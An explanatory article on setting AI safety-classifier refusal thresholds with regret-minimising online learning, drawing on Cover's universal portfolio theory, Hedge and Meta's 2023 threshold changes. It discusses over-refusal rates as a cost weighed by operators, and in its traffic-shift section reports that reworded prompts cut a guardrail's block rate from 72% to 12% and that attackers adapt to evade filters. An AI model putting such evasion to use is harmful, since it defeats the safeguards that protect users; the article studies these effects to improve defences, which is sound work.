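# Tuning AI Safety Thresholds by Regret Minimisation: What Universal Portfolio Guarantees Support

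## What is a safety threshold, and why adjust it automatically?

A safety threshold is the risk score at or above which an AI system refuses a request. In many deployed systems, a classifier, usually a smaller model than the one that writes the answers, gives every incoming request a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for requests that are more likely to be harmful. Operators usually pick the threshold using a sample of past traffic, and it may stop working as intended as the traffic changes. Online learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with repeated decisions on data arriving in sequence, has algorithms that could adjust the threshold automatically. One family of them, universal portfolio algorithms, comes from investment theory and has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data. How well that guarantee supports a claim about safety depends on how thresholds work and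 how traffic changes.

OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* gives the example of a single frame from a war film, which the company's classifier scores at 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. A violence threshold of 0.9 would let the frame through, while a threshold of 0.5 would block it. OpenAI leaves that choice to the operator. It also warns that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time" because it keeps upgrading the model, so a threshold can become outdated even if the users stay the same.

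### Misses and wrongful refusals

A miss is a harmful request that the system lets through, and a wrongful refusal is a harmless request that it refuses. Lowering the threshold makes the system refuse more requests of both kinds, so misses fall and wrongful refusals rise. Raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors while the classifier stays the same.

Suppose a system receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its operator assigns a loss of 1 to each wrongful refusal and 1,000 to each miss. The error counts below are invented for illustration.

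| Threshold | Misses | Wrongful refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 200 | 60,200 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 40,000 | 45,000 |

The middle setting has the lowest cost of these, although 4,000 of its 4,080 refusals are wrongful. Refusing nothing would cost 100,000 despite being the right decision for 99.99% of requests, so accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. Refusing everything would cost 999,900.

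Four thousand wrongful refusals in a million is 0.4%, which is about the rate at which they start to cause problems for real operators. An earlier version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this rate and a 23% computing overhead limited the system's viability.

A classifier's score of 0.86 expresses its confidence, which need not match how often requests with that score turn out to be harmful on a particular operator's traffic this month. Moving the threshold is a crude way to compensate for that mismatch. If the score were the true probability *p* that a request is harmful, the threshold could be fixed permanently from how much worse one error is than the other. Refusing would have the lower expected loss whenever 1,000*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* is above 1/1,001, or roughly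 0.1%, and this would hold for any traffic.

Operators make this trade deliberately. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on many requests that it knew were probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", wider than at any earlier launch, and states that it reduces misses but increases wrongful refusals. The company began even more cautiously in biology, blocking almost all queries, and later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. But as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, it did this by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. A better classifier can improve the whole table above, whereas an algorithm that tunes only the threshold has to choose from the existing rows.

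### How traffic changes

The mix of requests can change even if each type of request stays the same. Suppose the harmful requests in the running example rise from 100 to 300 in a million, and the classifier still catches the same share of them at each threshold. The total loss is now 64,000 at a threshold of 0.5 and 55,000 at 0.2, so the lower threshold is now better. The two break even at 240 harmful requests. Changes in the harmless traffic matter just as much. Operators often set a threshold so that it wrongly refuses only a small share of a sample of harmless requests, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that this share may not hold when the harmless traffic differs from the sample. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a test of guardrails for AI agents, a threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models flagged 15 of 192 from one model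 and 69 of 192 from the other after the tasks and document formats changed. Because both changed at once, their effects can't be separated.

If only the proportions of the classes have changed, reweighting the old data to match the new proportions can correct the problem. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that decide only their high-confidence cases and pass on the rest. When 30% of requests fell outside the system's remit, an outdated policy was right in 75% of the cases it decided. Exact reweighting brought that back to 93.5%, but the system then decided fewer than half of all cases.

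People can also reword the same kind of request. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guardrail model, on 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, and it blocked 72%. They then rewrote the prompts in three forms that were not in its training data, keeping the intent, and it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. (The paper's abstract compares the 12% with a reported accuracy of 95%, but that is a different measurement. The like-for-like fall is from 72%.) The test covered one guardrail and a small sample, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance. In the running example, if every harmful request took the worst of these forms and the catch at 0.5 fell in proportion, from 80 to about 13, the cost would rise from 24,000 to about 91,000, close to the cost of having no classifier.

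Lowering the threshold helps only if the reworded requests still score higher than most harmless ones. If their scores now fall among the harmless scores, no threshold works well, and the remedy is to update the classifier, as Yang and colleagues go on to do. The problem is worse when the text stays the same but its meaning changes, as when an innocent phrase becomes code for something else, because only fresh labels reveal the change. When *Available Guardrails* simulated a 2.5% shift of this sort, 2,000 probes detected only 11.3% of it.

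Finally, traffic changes because users react to the system itself. Attackers drop what the classifier blocks and look for what it lets through. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists "strategic adaptation to enforcement" among the things that degrade toxicity filters. Ordinary users adapt too. Human Rights Watch collected more than 1,000 reports of unjustified restrictions on Instagram and Facebook in late 2023. It found that some people deliberately misspelled words and substituted symbols to get past automated moderation, while others posted less. These reactions reduce the amount of harmless traffic and make some of it look evasive.

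Reactions are also hard to study with existing datasets. Xin and colleagues updated their model and raised the share of toxic comments it caught from 71% to 85% on one dataset and from 85% to 88% on another. But both datasets already existed, so none of the comments in them were written in response to DriftGuard's decisions. Unlike changes in mix or wording that come from outside, reactions depend on the threshold, which matters a great deal for the theory below.

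### Meta's thresholds in October 2023

Meta provides a well-documented case of a company changing its thresholds because traffic changed, although its classifiers remove social media posts instead of refusing requests. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent and graphic posts surged on Meta's platforms. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that Meta temporarily lowered its classifiers' confidence thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza. The change covered four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic content. According to the Board, it made violating posts less likely to stay up and mistaken removals more likely, which matches the table above.

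According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, Meta cut the threshold for Instagram comments from 80% to 40% after comments in the region rose five- to tenfold, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. The Journal's own story, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), describes the same two cuts and Meta employees' objections to the second. UPI (2023) reported that Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in the first three days of the war, over seven times the earlier daily rate. This increase is a poor measure of how much the traffic had changed, because a lower threshold produces more removals from the same posts.

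One of the mistaken removals reached the Oversight Board as the *Al-Shifa Hospital* case. A classifier had taken down a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, and Meta automatically rejected the user's appeal because of the classifier's score. Meta restored the video only after the Board took up the case. The Board wrote in its summary that the lowered threshold may have made matters worse. This is uncertain because the classifier reported high confidence, so the post might have come down under the old setting too.

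As of 11 December, more than two months after the attack, Meta had still not restored the thresholds. The war was not over, so this may have been a considered choice. Still, the episode illustrates adjustment by hand, with a few large steps taken under pressure and no stated rule for reversing them. Automation is appealing because it follows a rule written in advance that responds to errors as they come in. For instance, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a maintenance loop that repairs a light layer around a safety classifier as traffic shifts, and retrains the classifier only when repair fails within its label budget. Online learning theory offers less guidance on engineering, but it can be used to prove results about such rules.

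### Choosing a threshold round by round

Online learning treats the task as a repeated game. In each round the learner, here the program that sets the threshold, chooses a threshold, observes what happened, incurs a loss and updates its choice for the next round. In this example, a round is one day of a million requests, with the error rates from the earlier table, and reviewers establish by evening which requests were harmful. That assumption is generous, since such labels are scarce in practice. The learner starts at 0.5 and each morning adopts the threshold that would have given the lowest loss the day before. Losses are in thousands.

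| Day | Harmful requests | Learner's threshold | Learner's loss | Loss at 0.5 | Loss at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 24 | 24 | 45 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.5 | 64 | 64 | 55 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.2 | 55 | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.2 | 45 | 24 | 45 |
| Total | | | 188 | 176 | 200 |

When the surge begins on day 2, the learner's threshold is at 0.5. The learner lowers it for day 3, which is correct, but keeps it low for day 4, when the surge has passed.

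Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, meaning the single threshold that would have cost least had the operator kept it throughout. With θ_t for the threshold chosen in round *t* and ℓ_t(θ) for the loss of threshold θ in that round, regret after *T* rounds is

$$R_T = \big[\ell_1(\theta_1) + \cdots + \ell_T(\theta_T)\big] - \min_{\theta}\big[\ell_1(\theta) + \cdots + \ell_T(\theta)\big].$$

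Here the best fixed choice is 0.5, at 176,000, so the regret is 12,000. This benchmark is demanding because nobody could have known on day 1 which fixed threshold would do best, but it is also lax because it keeps the same threshold every day. An operator who foresaw each day's traffic and switched thresholds accordingly would have paid 158,000, for a regret of minus 18,000.

Copying yesterday's best threshold has no useful guarantee. If quiet days of 100 harmful requests alternate with busy days of 300, the learner is at the wrong threshold every day from the second on, and its regret keeps growing by about 10,500 a day. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret *R_T*/*T* shrinks towards zero. Some algorithms achieve this, and as *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes, their guarantees need no statistical assumptions about where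 the data come from, which makes them attractive for traffic that nobody can model.

The theory is general because it treats the losses as chosen by an adversary. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) gives the two standard versions. An oblivious adversary can choose any losses but must fix the whole sequence in advance. An adaptive adversary picks each round's losses after seeing the learner's past choices. A surge caused by a war is oblivious, since it would have happened at any threshold. People who probe the system and return when they find a gap are adaptive.

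Regret can be calculated in either case, but against an adaptive adversary it no longer measures how much better the operator would have done with a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold determined the traffic over the four days above, with any day at 0.5 drawing 300 harmful requests the next day and any day at 0.2 drawing only 100. The table is fully consistent with this. Keeping 0.5 throughout would then have drawn 300 harmful requests on day 4 as well, for a total loss of 216,000 instead of the 176,000 calculated from the table's traffic. Keeping 0.2 would have prevented the surge, for a total loss of 180,000 instead of 200,000. The better fixed threshold was 0.2, but the regret calculation picks 0.5 because it scores every alternative on traffic that the learner's own choices caused. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, called the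 standard definition inadequate in this setting and proposed policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss from a fixed choice had the environment reacted to that choice. By that measure, the learner's loss over the four days was 8,000 more than if it had kept 0.2.

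## What does the universal portfolio theorem guarantee?

The universal portfolio theorem concerns an investor who divides money among several assets each period without knowing future prices. It guarantees that, for any sequence of prices, one method of dividing the money makes it grow as fast in the long run as the best fixed proportions chosen in hindsight would. This is a regret bound like those described above, but the investor chooses proportions instead of a threshold, and gains multiply from one period to the next instead of adding up.

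### Constant rebalanced portfolios

An asset's price relative is its closing price divided by its opening price for one period, so 1.1 means a rise of 10% and 0 means a total loss. A portfolio **b** lists the share of wealth in each of *m* assets. The shares add up to 1 and none is negative, which rules out borrowing and short selling. A constant rebalanced portfolio restores the same shares at the start of every period. With *x*_{t,j} for the price relative of asset *j* in period *t*, an initial wealth of 1 becomes

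$$S_T(\mathbf{b}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j x_{t,j}.$$

Blum and Kalai (1999), in *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs*, give an example in which rebalancing makes money. One asset keeps a constant price, like cash. The other is a stock that alternately halves and doubles in price from one period to the next. Neither gains anything over two periods. An investor who splits $100 evenly has $75 after the stock halves, with $25 in the stock and $50 in cash. Moving $12.50 into the stock restores the even split, and when the stock doubles the total rises to $112.50. Over the two periods, the money has grown by a factor of 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125. After 20 periods the investor has about $325, whereas someone who split the money evenly at the start and never traded again still has $100. The gain comes from buying the stock after each fall and selling some after each rise.

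A portfolio with a share *b* in the stock grows by a factor of (1 − *b*/2)(1 + *b*) = 1 + *b*(1 − *b*)/2 over two periods. This is largest at *b* = ½, so the even split is the best constant rebalanced portfolio in this market. The best portfolio varies by market, and nobody can identify it until the last period is over. Keeping everything in one asset is also a constant rebalanced portfolio, so the best one always does at least as well as the best single asset.

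Write $S_T^*$ for the wealth of the best constant rebalanced portfolio and $\hat S_T$ for the investor's own wealth. The regret is

$$R_T = \ln S_T^* - \ln \hat S_T.$$

This matches the earlier definition if each period's loss is the negative logarithm of the factor by which wealth grows, because logarithms turn products into sums. A strategy is universal if *R_T*/*T* shrinks to zero on every sequence of prices.

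### Cover's algorithm

*The Cost of Achieving the Best Portfolio in Hindsight* (Ordentlich and Cover, 1998) describes several simple strategies that fail this test. Suppose an investor buys equal amounts of two assets and never trades. If the first asset becomes worthless on day 1 while the second doubles, and the reverse happens on day 2, the investor has nothing left. Restoring an even split after day 1 would have preserved the original sum. But always restoring an even split fails in a market where the first asset doubles every day and any money in the second is lost. The investor's wealth never changes, while holding only the first asset would have multiplied it by 2^*T* over *T* days. Switching to whichever portfolio has done best so far can lead to bankruptcy on the second day, and copying yesterday's best threshold has the same weakness.

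The information theorist Thomas Cover avoided picking a winner at all. The algorithm that Cover (1991) introduced in *Universal Portfolios* invests in a weighted average of all constant rebalanced portfolios, and the weight of each is the wealth that it would have earned so far:

$$\hat{\mathbf{b}}_{t+1} = \frac{\int \mathbf{b}\, S_t(\mathbf{b})\, d\mu(\mathbf{b})}{\int S_t(\mathbf{b})\, d\mu(\mathbf{b})}.$$

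The prior μ sets the weights before any prices are known. Cover used a uniform prior, which treats all portfolios alike at the start.

In the market of cash and an alternating stock, the algorithm begins with half its money in the stock. After the stock halves, portfolios with less stock have done better, so the average share in the stock drops to 4/9. The stock then doubles, which multiplies wealth by 1 + 4/9. Over the two periods the algorithm gains about 8.3%, compared with 12.5% for the even split, and its share in the stock returns to ½.

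Cover also describes the algorithm in terms of fund managers. Imagine one manager for every constant rebalanced portfolio, with the initial money divided equally among them. Each manager rebalances a separate account and no money moves between accounts. The successful managers come to hold more of the money, so the pooled holdings follow the formula above automatically. The investor's final wealth is then simply the average of the managers' results:

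$$\hat S_T = \int S_T(\mathbf{b})\, d\mu(\mathbf{b}).$$

After 20 periods in the example, this average is about $234 for an initial $100, compared with $325 for the best manager.

### Why the average keeps up with the best

Cover proved that averaging over countless managers matches the long-run growth rate of the best one, even though most of them are mediocre. His proof was fairly long and assumed that price relatives stay within fixed bounds. Blum and Kalai found a much shorter proof that doesn't need the bounds. They argue that portfolios close to the best one earn nearly as much as it does, and that enough of the initial money starts in those portfolios.

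Let **b**\* be the best constant rebalanced portfolio. Consider a portfolio that invests a fraction 1 − α of its money exactly as **b**\* does and the remaining α in any way at all:

$$\mathbf{b} = (1-\alpha)\mathbf{b}^* + \alpha \mathbf{z}.$$

In each period, this portfolio's growth factor is at least 1 − α times that of **b**\*, since the remaining money cannot have negative value. After *T* periods, its wealth is therefore at least (1 − α)^*T* times that of **b**\*.

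The portfolios of this form make up a copy of the whole set of portfolios, shrunk by a factor of α in each of its *m* − 1 dimensions. Under a uniform prior, they start with a fraction α^{*m*−1} of the money. Now set α = 1/(*T* + 1). Each of these portfolios ends with more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the best portfolio's wealth, so

$$\hat S_T \ge \frac{S_T^*}{e\,(T+1)^{m-1}}.$$

For example, suppose there are two assets and 10,000 periods, and the best portfolio turns out to be an even split. The nearby portfolios have between 49.995% and 50.005% in the first asset. Together they start with one ten-thousandth of the money, but each dollar in them grows to at least about 37% of what it would have reached in the best portfolio.

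This argument counts only the managers within one chosen distance of **b**\*. Counting managers at every distance removes the factor *e*. With two assets, at least a fraction 1 − *y*^{1/*T*} of the managers earn *y* times the best portfolio's wealth or more, and integrating over *y* from 0 to 1 gives 1/(*T* + 1). The general result is

$$R_T \le (m-1)\ln(T+1).$$

Orton's survey *An Introduction To Regret Minimization In Algorithmic Trading* (2017) reproduces this proof but prints *m* + 1 where the derivation gives *m* − 1. The proof does not depend on how the prices arose. It requires that price relatives are never negative and that the investor can work out afterwards what every portfolio would have earned.

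### How much wealth the guarantee gives up

The uniform prior does worst when the best portfolio puts everything in one asset, because good managers then exist on only one side of it. Suppose the first asset always keeps its value and the second always loses everything. After *T* periods, a manager with a share *b* in the first asset has *b*^*T* of the starting money, and the average of *b*^*T* over all managers is exactly 1/(*T* + 1). When the best portfolio is well inside the range, the loss is much smaller. In Cover's analysis, the universal portfolio's final wealth is then below the best portfolio's by a factor proportional to √*T*.

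Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, got the worst case down to roughly √*T* as well by giving more of the initial money to extreme portfolios. For two assets, their prior is the Beta(½,½) distribution, with density 1/(π√(*b*(1 − *b*))). It guarantees

$$R_T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(\pi(T+1)\big),$$

which is about half the earlier bound when *T* is large. For *m* assets, the best portfolio's wealth is at most 2(*T* + 1)^{(*m*−1)/2} times the investor's.

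Ordentlich and Cover then worked out the best guarantee that any strategy could have. They treated the problem as a game in which the investor announces a strategy, and an opponent who knows it picks the price sequence that makes the investor's share of the benchmark's wealth as small as possible. For two assets, the largest share that the investor can guarantee is *V_T*, where

$$\frac{1}{V_T} = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \binom{T}{k}\left(\frac{k}{T}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{T-k}{T}\right)^{T-k} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi T}{2}}.$$

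They give a strategy that achieves this. To prove that no strategy can do better, they consider the 2^*T* possible markets in which every period preserves the money in one asset and destroys the money in the other. For any strategy, the investor's final wealth summed over all these markets is exactly 1, because the fractions of wealth in the two assets add up to 1 in each period. The benchmark's wealth summed over the same markets is 1/*V_T*, so in at least one market the investor has no more than *V_T* times the benchmark's wealth. With two periods, the benchmark ends with 1 if the same asset survives twice and with ¼ if each survives once. Its wealth summed over the four markets is 2.5, so no strategy can guarantee more than 40% of the benchmark's wealth.

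The table gives the guaranteed share of the benchmark's wealth for two assets. The last column shows the best possible guarantee spread evenly over the periods.

| Periods | Uniform prior | Beta(½,½) prior | Best possible | Shortfall per period (best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 | 37% |
| 100 | 1/101 | about 1/18 | about 1/13 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 1/10,001 | about 1/177 | about 1/125 | 0.05% |

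The strategy with the best possible guarantee requires knowing the number of periods in advance. Ordentlich and Cover report that the Beta(½,½) version, which doesn't require this, has a guarantee within a factor of √(2π), about 2.5, of the best possible for any number of periods.

Results on real stocks have been far better than these figures. Cover tested the uniform version on Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, which he picked for their volatility. Over the 22 years to 1985, the two stocks rose by factors of 8.9 and 4.1. The best constant rebalanced portfolio rose by a factor of 73.6 and the algorithm by 38.7, more than half as much, although the theorem guarantees less than 1/5,000 of the best portfolio's growth over that many trading days. With IBM and Coca-Cola, whose prices moved together, the algorithm barely beat the individual stocks. These tests ignored trading costs. Blum and Kalai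 proved that a commission *c* on purchases weakens the uniform guarantee only as much as lengthening the horizon from *T* to (1 + *c*)*T* would, because the benchmark pays commission too. Actual profits fall more, and in their tests with a 2% commission on purchases and sales, the large gains disappeared.

The universal portfolio's regret bound is tight in Kelly markets, where only one asset pays anything in each period, as in a horse race. Orabona and Jun (2021) point this out in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, and call it a general misconception that regret bounds are always pessimistic. This matters for safety thresholds because the two-asset market that Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) construct to set a threshold in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* is a Kelly market.

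### Why an investor can accept 1/125 of the benchmark

A guarantee of 1/125 of the benchmark's wealth is stronger than it sounds, because a constant factor matters less and less as wealth compounds. In the market of cash and an alternating stock, the best portfolio grows by about 6% per period on average, so it multiplies its wealth by 125 in 82 periods. An investor with 1/125 of its wealth after 10,000 periods is therefore 82 periods behind. After a million periods the guaranteed share is only about 1/1,250, but the investor is still no more than 121 periods behind. The guaranteed share shrinks like 1/√*T* while the benchmark's wealth grows exponentially, so the investor's average growth rate approaches the benchmark's.

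This is less comforting if the benchmark hardly grows. If the best fixed portfolio multiplies its wealth by only 100 over 10,000 periods, an investor with the best possible guarantee could still lose a fifth of their initial money. The reasoning also depends on compounding, so it would not justify an operator accepting 125 times as many misses, which add up rather than compound.

### What the theorem still assumes

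The theorem makes no assumption about the distribution of prices, but it does assume a good deal about the problem.

The theorem's benchmark is a fixed portfolio, and Cover acknowledged that the case for the algorithm rests almost entirely on accepting that benchmark as a natural goal. If two assets both lose 1% in every period, the algorithm has zero regret, but it loses more than 99% of its value in 500 periods, as does every other portfolio. For some more ambitious benchmarks, no such guarantee is possible. Blum and Kalai proved that, even without trading costs, no strategy can always match the growth rate of the best portfolio that returns to a fixed split only in periods chosen with hindsight.

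The goal is to increase the logarithm of wealth. On this scale, falling from $200 to $100 is as bad as falling from $100 to $50, and losing everything is infinitely bad. Economists have disputed this goal for decades, and Cover cites Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton among the critics. In the abstract of a 2008 talk, *The Natural Mathematics Arising in Information Theory and Investment*, Cover conceded that growth rate is "considered a controversial investment goal" and suggested that graceful mathematics might be a sign of the right approach. That gives an investor with different preferences little reason to adopt the goal. The mathematics is still correct for anyone whose losses have this logarithmic form, so the dispute is about where the theorem applies.

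The investor also has to see the price relative of every asset, including assets not held. Otherwise the investor cannot calculate what the other portfolios would have earned or update their weights. Stock exchanges publish this information, but in many other problems the decision-maker sees much less. In the foreword to the current edition of Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a spam filter, which users can correct only on the messages it delivered. A system that refuses requests may have the same difficulty.

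Finally, the regret shows what a fixed portfolio would actually have earned only if the investor's trades do not move prices. The regret bound holds even against an adaptive adversary. The algorithm uses no randomness, so an opponent who knows it can calculate all its choices in advance and gains nothing by waiting to observe them. But when trades move prices, as a large investor's purchases can, the theorem does not bound the policy regret defined earlier.

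### Does the market have to be stationary?

The regret bound holds even when the market is non-stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour changes over time. It holds through crashes, trends and price sequences designed to defeat the algorithm. However, the market's statistical behaviour does affect whether the best fixed portfolio is a good benchmark.

The case for using the best fixed portfolio as a benchmark is strongest when returns are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every period's returns come from the same distribution and past returns don't help predict the next. Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that no strategy then has a higher long-run growth rate than the best fixed portfolio. If a fair coin decides in each period whether the stock in the example halves or doubles, that portfolio is the even split. Choosing it in advance requires knowing the distribution,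 but Cover showed that the universal portfolio reaches the same growth rate without that knowledge, provided that the best portfolio is unique and includes some of every asset.

Stationarity alone does not ensure that the best fixed portfolio does as well as switching between stock and cash. Suppose the stock again strictly alternates between halving and doubling, with a single coin toss deciding which comes first. This market is stationary because at any fixed date the stock is equally likely to halve or double, and it always alternates from then on. But an investor who sees one period's result can predict all the later ones. Holding cash before each fall and the stock before each rise doubles the money every two periods. If the investor also knows the first move, $100 becomes $102,400 over 20 periods, compared with $325 for the best fixed portfolio.

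The universal portfolio makes $234 in this market, and it would make the same from 20 coin tosses that produced ten falls and ten rises. Its final wealth depends on which price relatives occur but not on their order, and the same is true of its benchmark. Cover presented this as an advantage, since the crash of 1929 would do no more harm than the same bad days scattered among good ones. But it also prevents the algorithm from profiting from patterns in time, even though its holdings change every period, and limits how well it can respond to drift.

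Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, analysed the strategy that chooses, in each period, the portfolio with the highest expected logarithm of return given everything that has happened so far. They proved that no other strategy without knowledge of the future can have a higher long-run growth rate, whatever the distribution of the market. If the market is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that all its statistics can be learned from one long history, this growth rate converges to the highest expected log return given the entire past. If returns are independent and identically distributed, the past is irrelevant and the strategy reduces to Breiman's fixed portfolio. The investor has to know the distribution of the next returns given the past, which Cover's algorithm was designed not to require.

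Cover and Ordentlich offer a partial remedy, in which the investor sorts periods into *k* states using any information available beforehand and runs a separate universal portfolio for each state. The benchmark becomes the best choice of one fixed portfolio per state. In the alternating market, the previous period's move can serve as the state. With uniform priors and ten periods in each state, the two portfolios together turn $100 into about $3,380 over 20 periods, ten times as much as the best single fixed portfolio. With the Beta(½,½) prior, two assets and *k* states, the regret against the stronger benchmark is at most *k* ln 2 + (*k*/2) ln(*T* + 1), so each additional state weakens the guarantee. The investor must also choose the states in advance, and the theorem provides no method for finding predictive ones.

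## Is choosing a threshold the same problem as choosing a portfolio?

Choosing a threshold is similar enough to choosing a portfolio that the wealth argument still applies, but it gives a weaker guarantee. An investor wants to maximise the logarithm of wealth, while an operator wants to minimise a total of misses and wrongful refusals. Converting the first objective into the second makes regret grow like the square root of the number of rounds instead of its logarithm. If the threshold can take any value between 0 and 1, no algorithm has a useful guarantee for some sequences of requests.

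### Thresholds as assets

We can treat each of *N* candidate thresholds, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, as an asset. A round is now a single request instead of a day. Let $c_{t,i}$ be the loss of threshold *i* on request *t*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the running example, the loss is 1 for a miss, 0.001 for a wrongful refusal and 0 for a correct decision. The asset's price relative is $1 - \eta c_{t,i}$, where the operator picks η between 0 and ½. Its value then falls by a fraction η with every miss and by a thousandth of that fraction with every wrongful refusal. No asset ever gains value, so the most valuable one is roughly the threshold with the lowest total loss.

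The learner starts with equal wealth in every threshold and never trades. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2008) analyses this rule under the name *prod*. Buying and holding was a poor strategy against constant rebalanced portfolios, but here the benchmark is a single threshold. The loss from mixing thresholds in fixed proportions is the weighted average of their individual losses, so no mixture beats the best single threshold.

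A system can't partly refuse a request the way an investor can split money across assets, so the learner draws one threshold at random for each request, choosing each with probability equal to its share of the wealth. The system therefore refuses a request that scores 0.43 with probability equal to the total share held in thresholds of 0.43 or below.

Unlike Cover's algorithm, this one needs such randomness. Orabona shows why with two experts, the options a learner chooses between. If the learner follows a deterministic rule, a hostile source can predict its choice each round and make only that expert wrong. After *T* rounds the learner has made *T* errors, while the better expert has made at most *T*/2. The guarantee therefore assumes that a request and its true label do not depend on the current draw, although they may depend on earlier ones.

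### Where the logarithm is lost

Write $\hat c_t$ for the learner's expected cost on request *t*, which is the average of the candidates' costs weighted by their shares of wealth. The learner's total wealth shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta \hat c_t$. Since 1/*N* of the money began in the best threshold, with costs $c_{t,*}$, and stayed there,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta \hat c_t) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{N} \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta c_{t,*}).$$

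The learner's log wealth is therefore at most ln *N* below the best asset's. This bound doesn't grow with *T*, so up to this point the threshold problem looks easier than Cover's.

The trouble comes in translating wealth back into cost. The logarithm of 1 − *z* is at most −*z*, and for *z* between 0 and ½ it is at least −*z* − *z*². Applying the first fact to the learner and the second to the best threshold, then dividing by η, gives

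$$\hat L - L^* \ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_{t,*}^2 \ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \eta T,$$

where $\hat L$ is the learner's expected total cost and $L^*$ the best threshold's total cost. If η is small, wealth tracks cost almost exactly, but every unit of log wealth then stands for 1/η units of cost, so the harmless-looking ln *N* becomes large. If η is large, the second term takes over. Setting η = √(ln *N*/*T*) balances the two and gives regret of at most 2√(*T* ln *N*), provided that *T* is at least 4 ln *N*.

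A closely related algorithm, Hedge, multiplies each threshold's weight by $e^{-\eta c}$ instead of 1 − η*c*. Its analysis improves the constant in the bound, which *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) gives as √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

Without further assumptions, an operator can't avoid regret that grows like √*T*, because hedging helps an operator less than an investor. Money split between two assets earns a log return at least as high as the average of their separate log returns, and usually higher, whereas a random choice between two thresholds has an expected loss exactly equal to the average of their losses. Ben-David and colleagues prove a lower bound using sequences in which coin tosses decide the labels. Any learner is then wrong half the time on average, while the best rule in hindsight does slightly better by luck, with an advantage that grows like √*T*.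 With 100 thresholds, a million requests and a loss of 1 per error, their result implies that every algorithm has regret of at least about 866 on some sequence.

### What the bound allows on one day's traffic

With 100 candidates and the million requests of the running example, Hedge's regret bound is √(1,000,000 × 4.605 / 2), or about 1,517. A miss counts as a loss of 1, so the bound allows regret equivalent to 1,517 misses on a day with only 100 harmful requests. Even refusing every harmless request and letting every harmful one through would give a total loss of only about 1,100, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any outcome.

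The average improves with time. Letting everything through incurs a loss of 100 a day, compared with 24 for the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier table, so it adds at least 76 a day in regret. The bound grows more slowly, and this regret would exceed it after about 400 days of similar traffic.

This is partly due to the algorithm itself, not just a loose proof. To get this bound, Hedge uses a learning rate tuned for the worst case, η = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), which is about 0.006 here, so one miss lowers a threshold's weight by about 0.6%. By the end of the day, a threshold too high to refuse anything would still have 63% of the weight of the threshold at 0.5.

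Giving harm more weight doesn't help either. The proof requires losses between 0 and 1, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that if losses can be as large as *M*, the basic bound grows in proportion to *M*. Suppose the operator decides that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, rather than 1,000 times. The permitted regret rises from about 1.5 million wrongful refusals to 15 million, which is still equivalent to 1,517 misses.

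### Better bounds when one threshold already works well

The derivation above was wasteful in its last step, where it replaced the sum of the best threshold's squared costs with *T*. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so that sum is at most *L*\*. Regret is then at most ln *N*/η + η*L*\*, and the number of requests drops out. Results of this kind are called small-loss or first-order bounds, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues credit the original to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in 1997. In the form that Ben-David and colleagues give, with η tuned to *L*\*, it is

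$$\hat L - L^* \ \le\ \sqrt{2 L^* \ln N} + \ln N.$$

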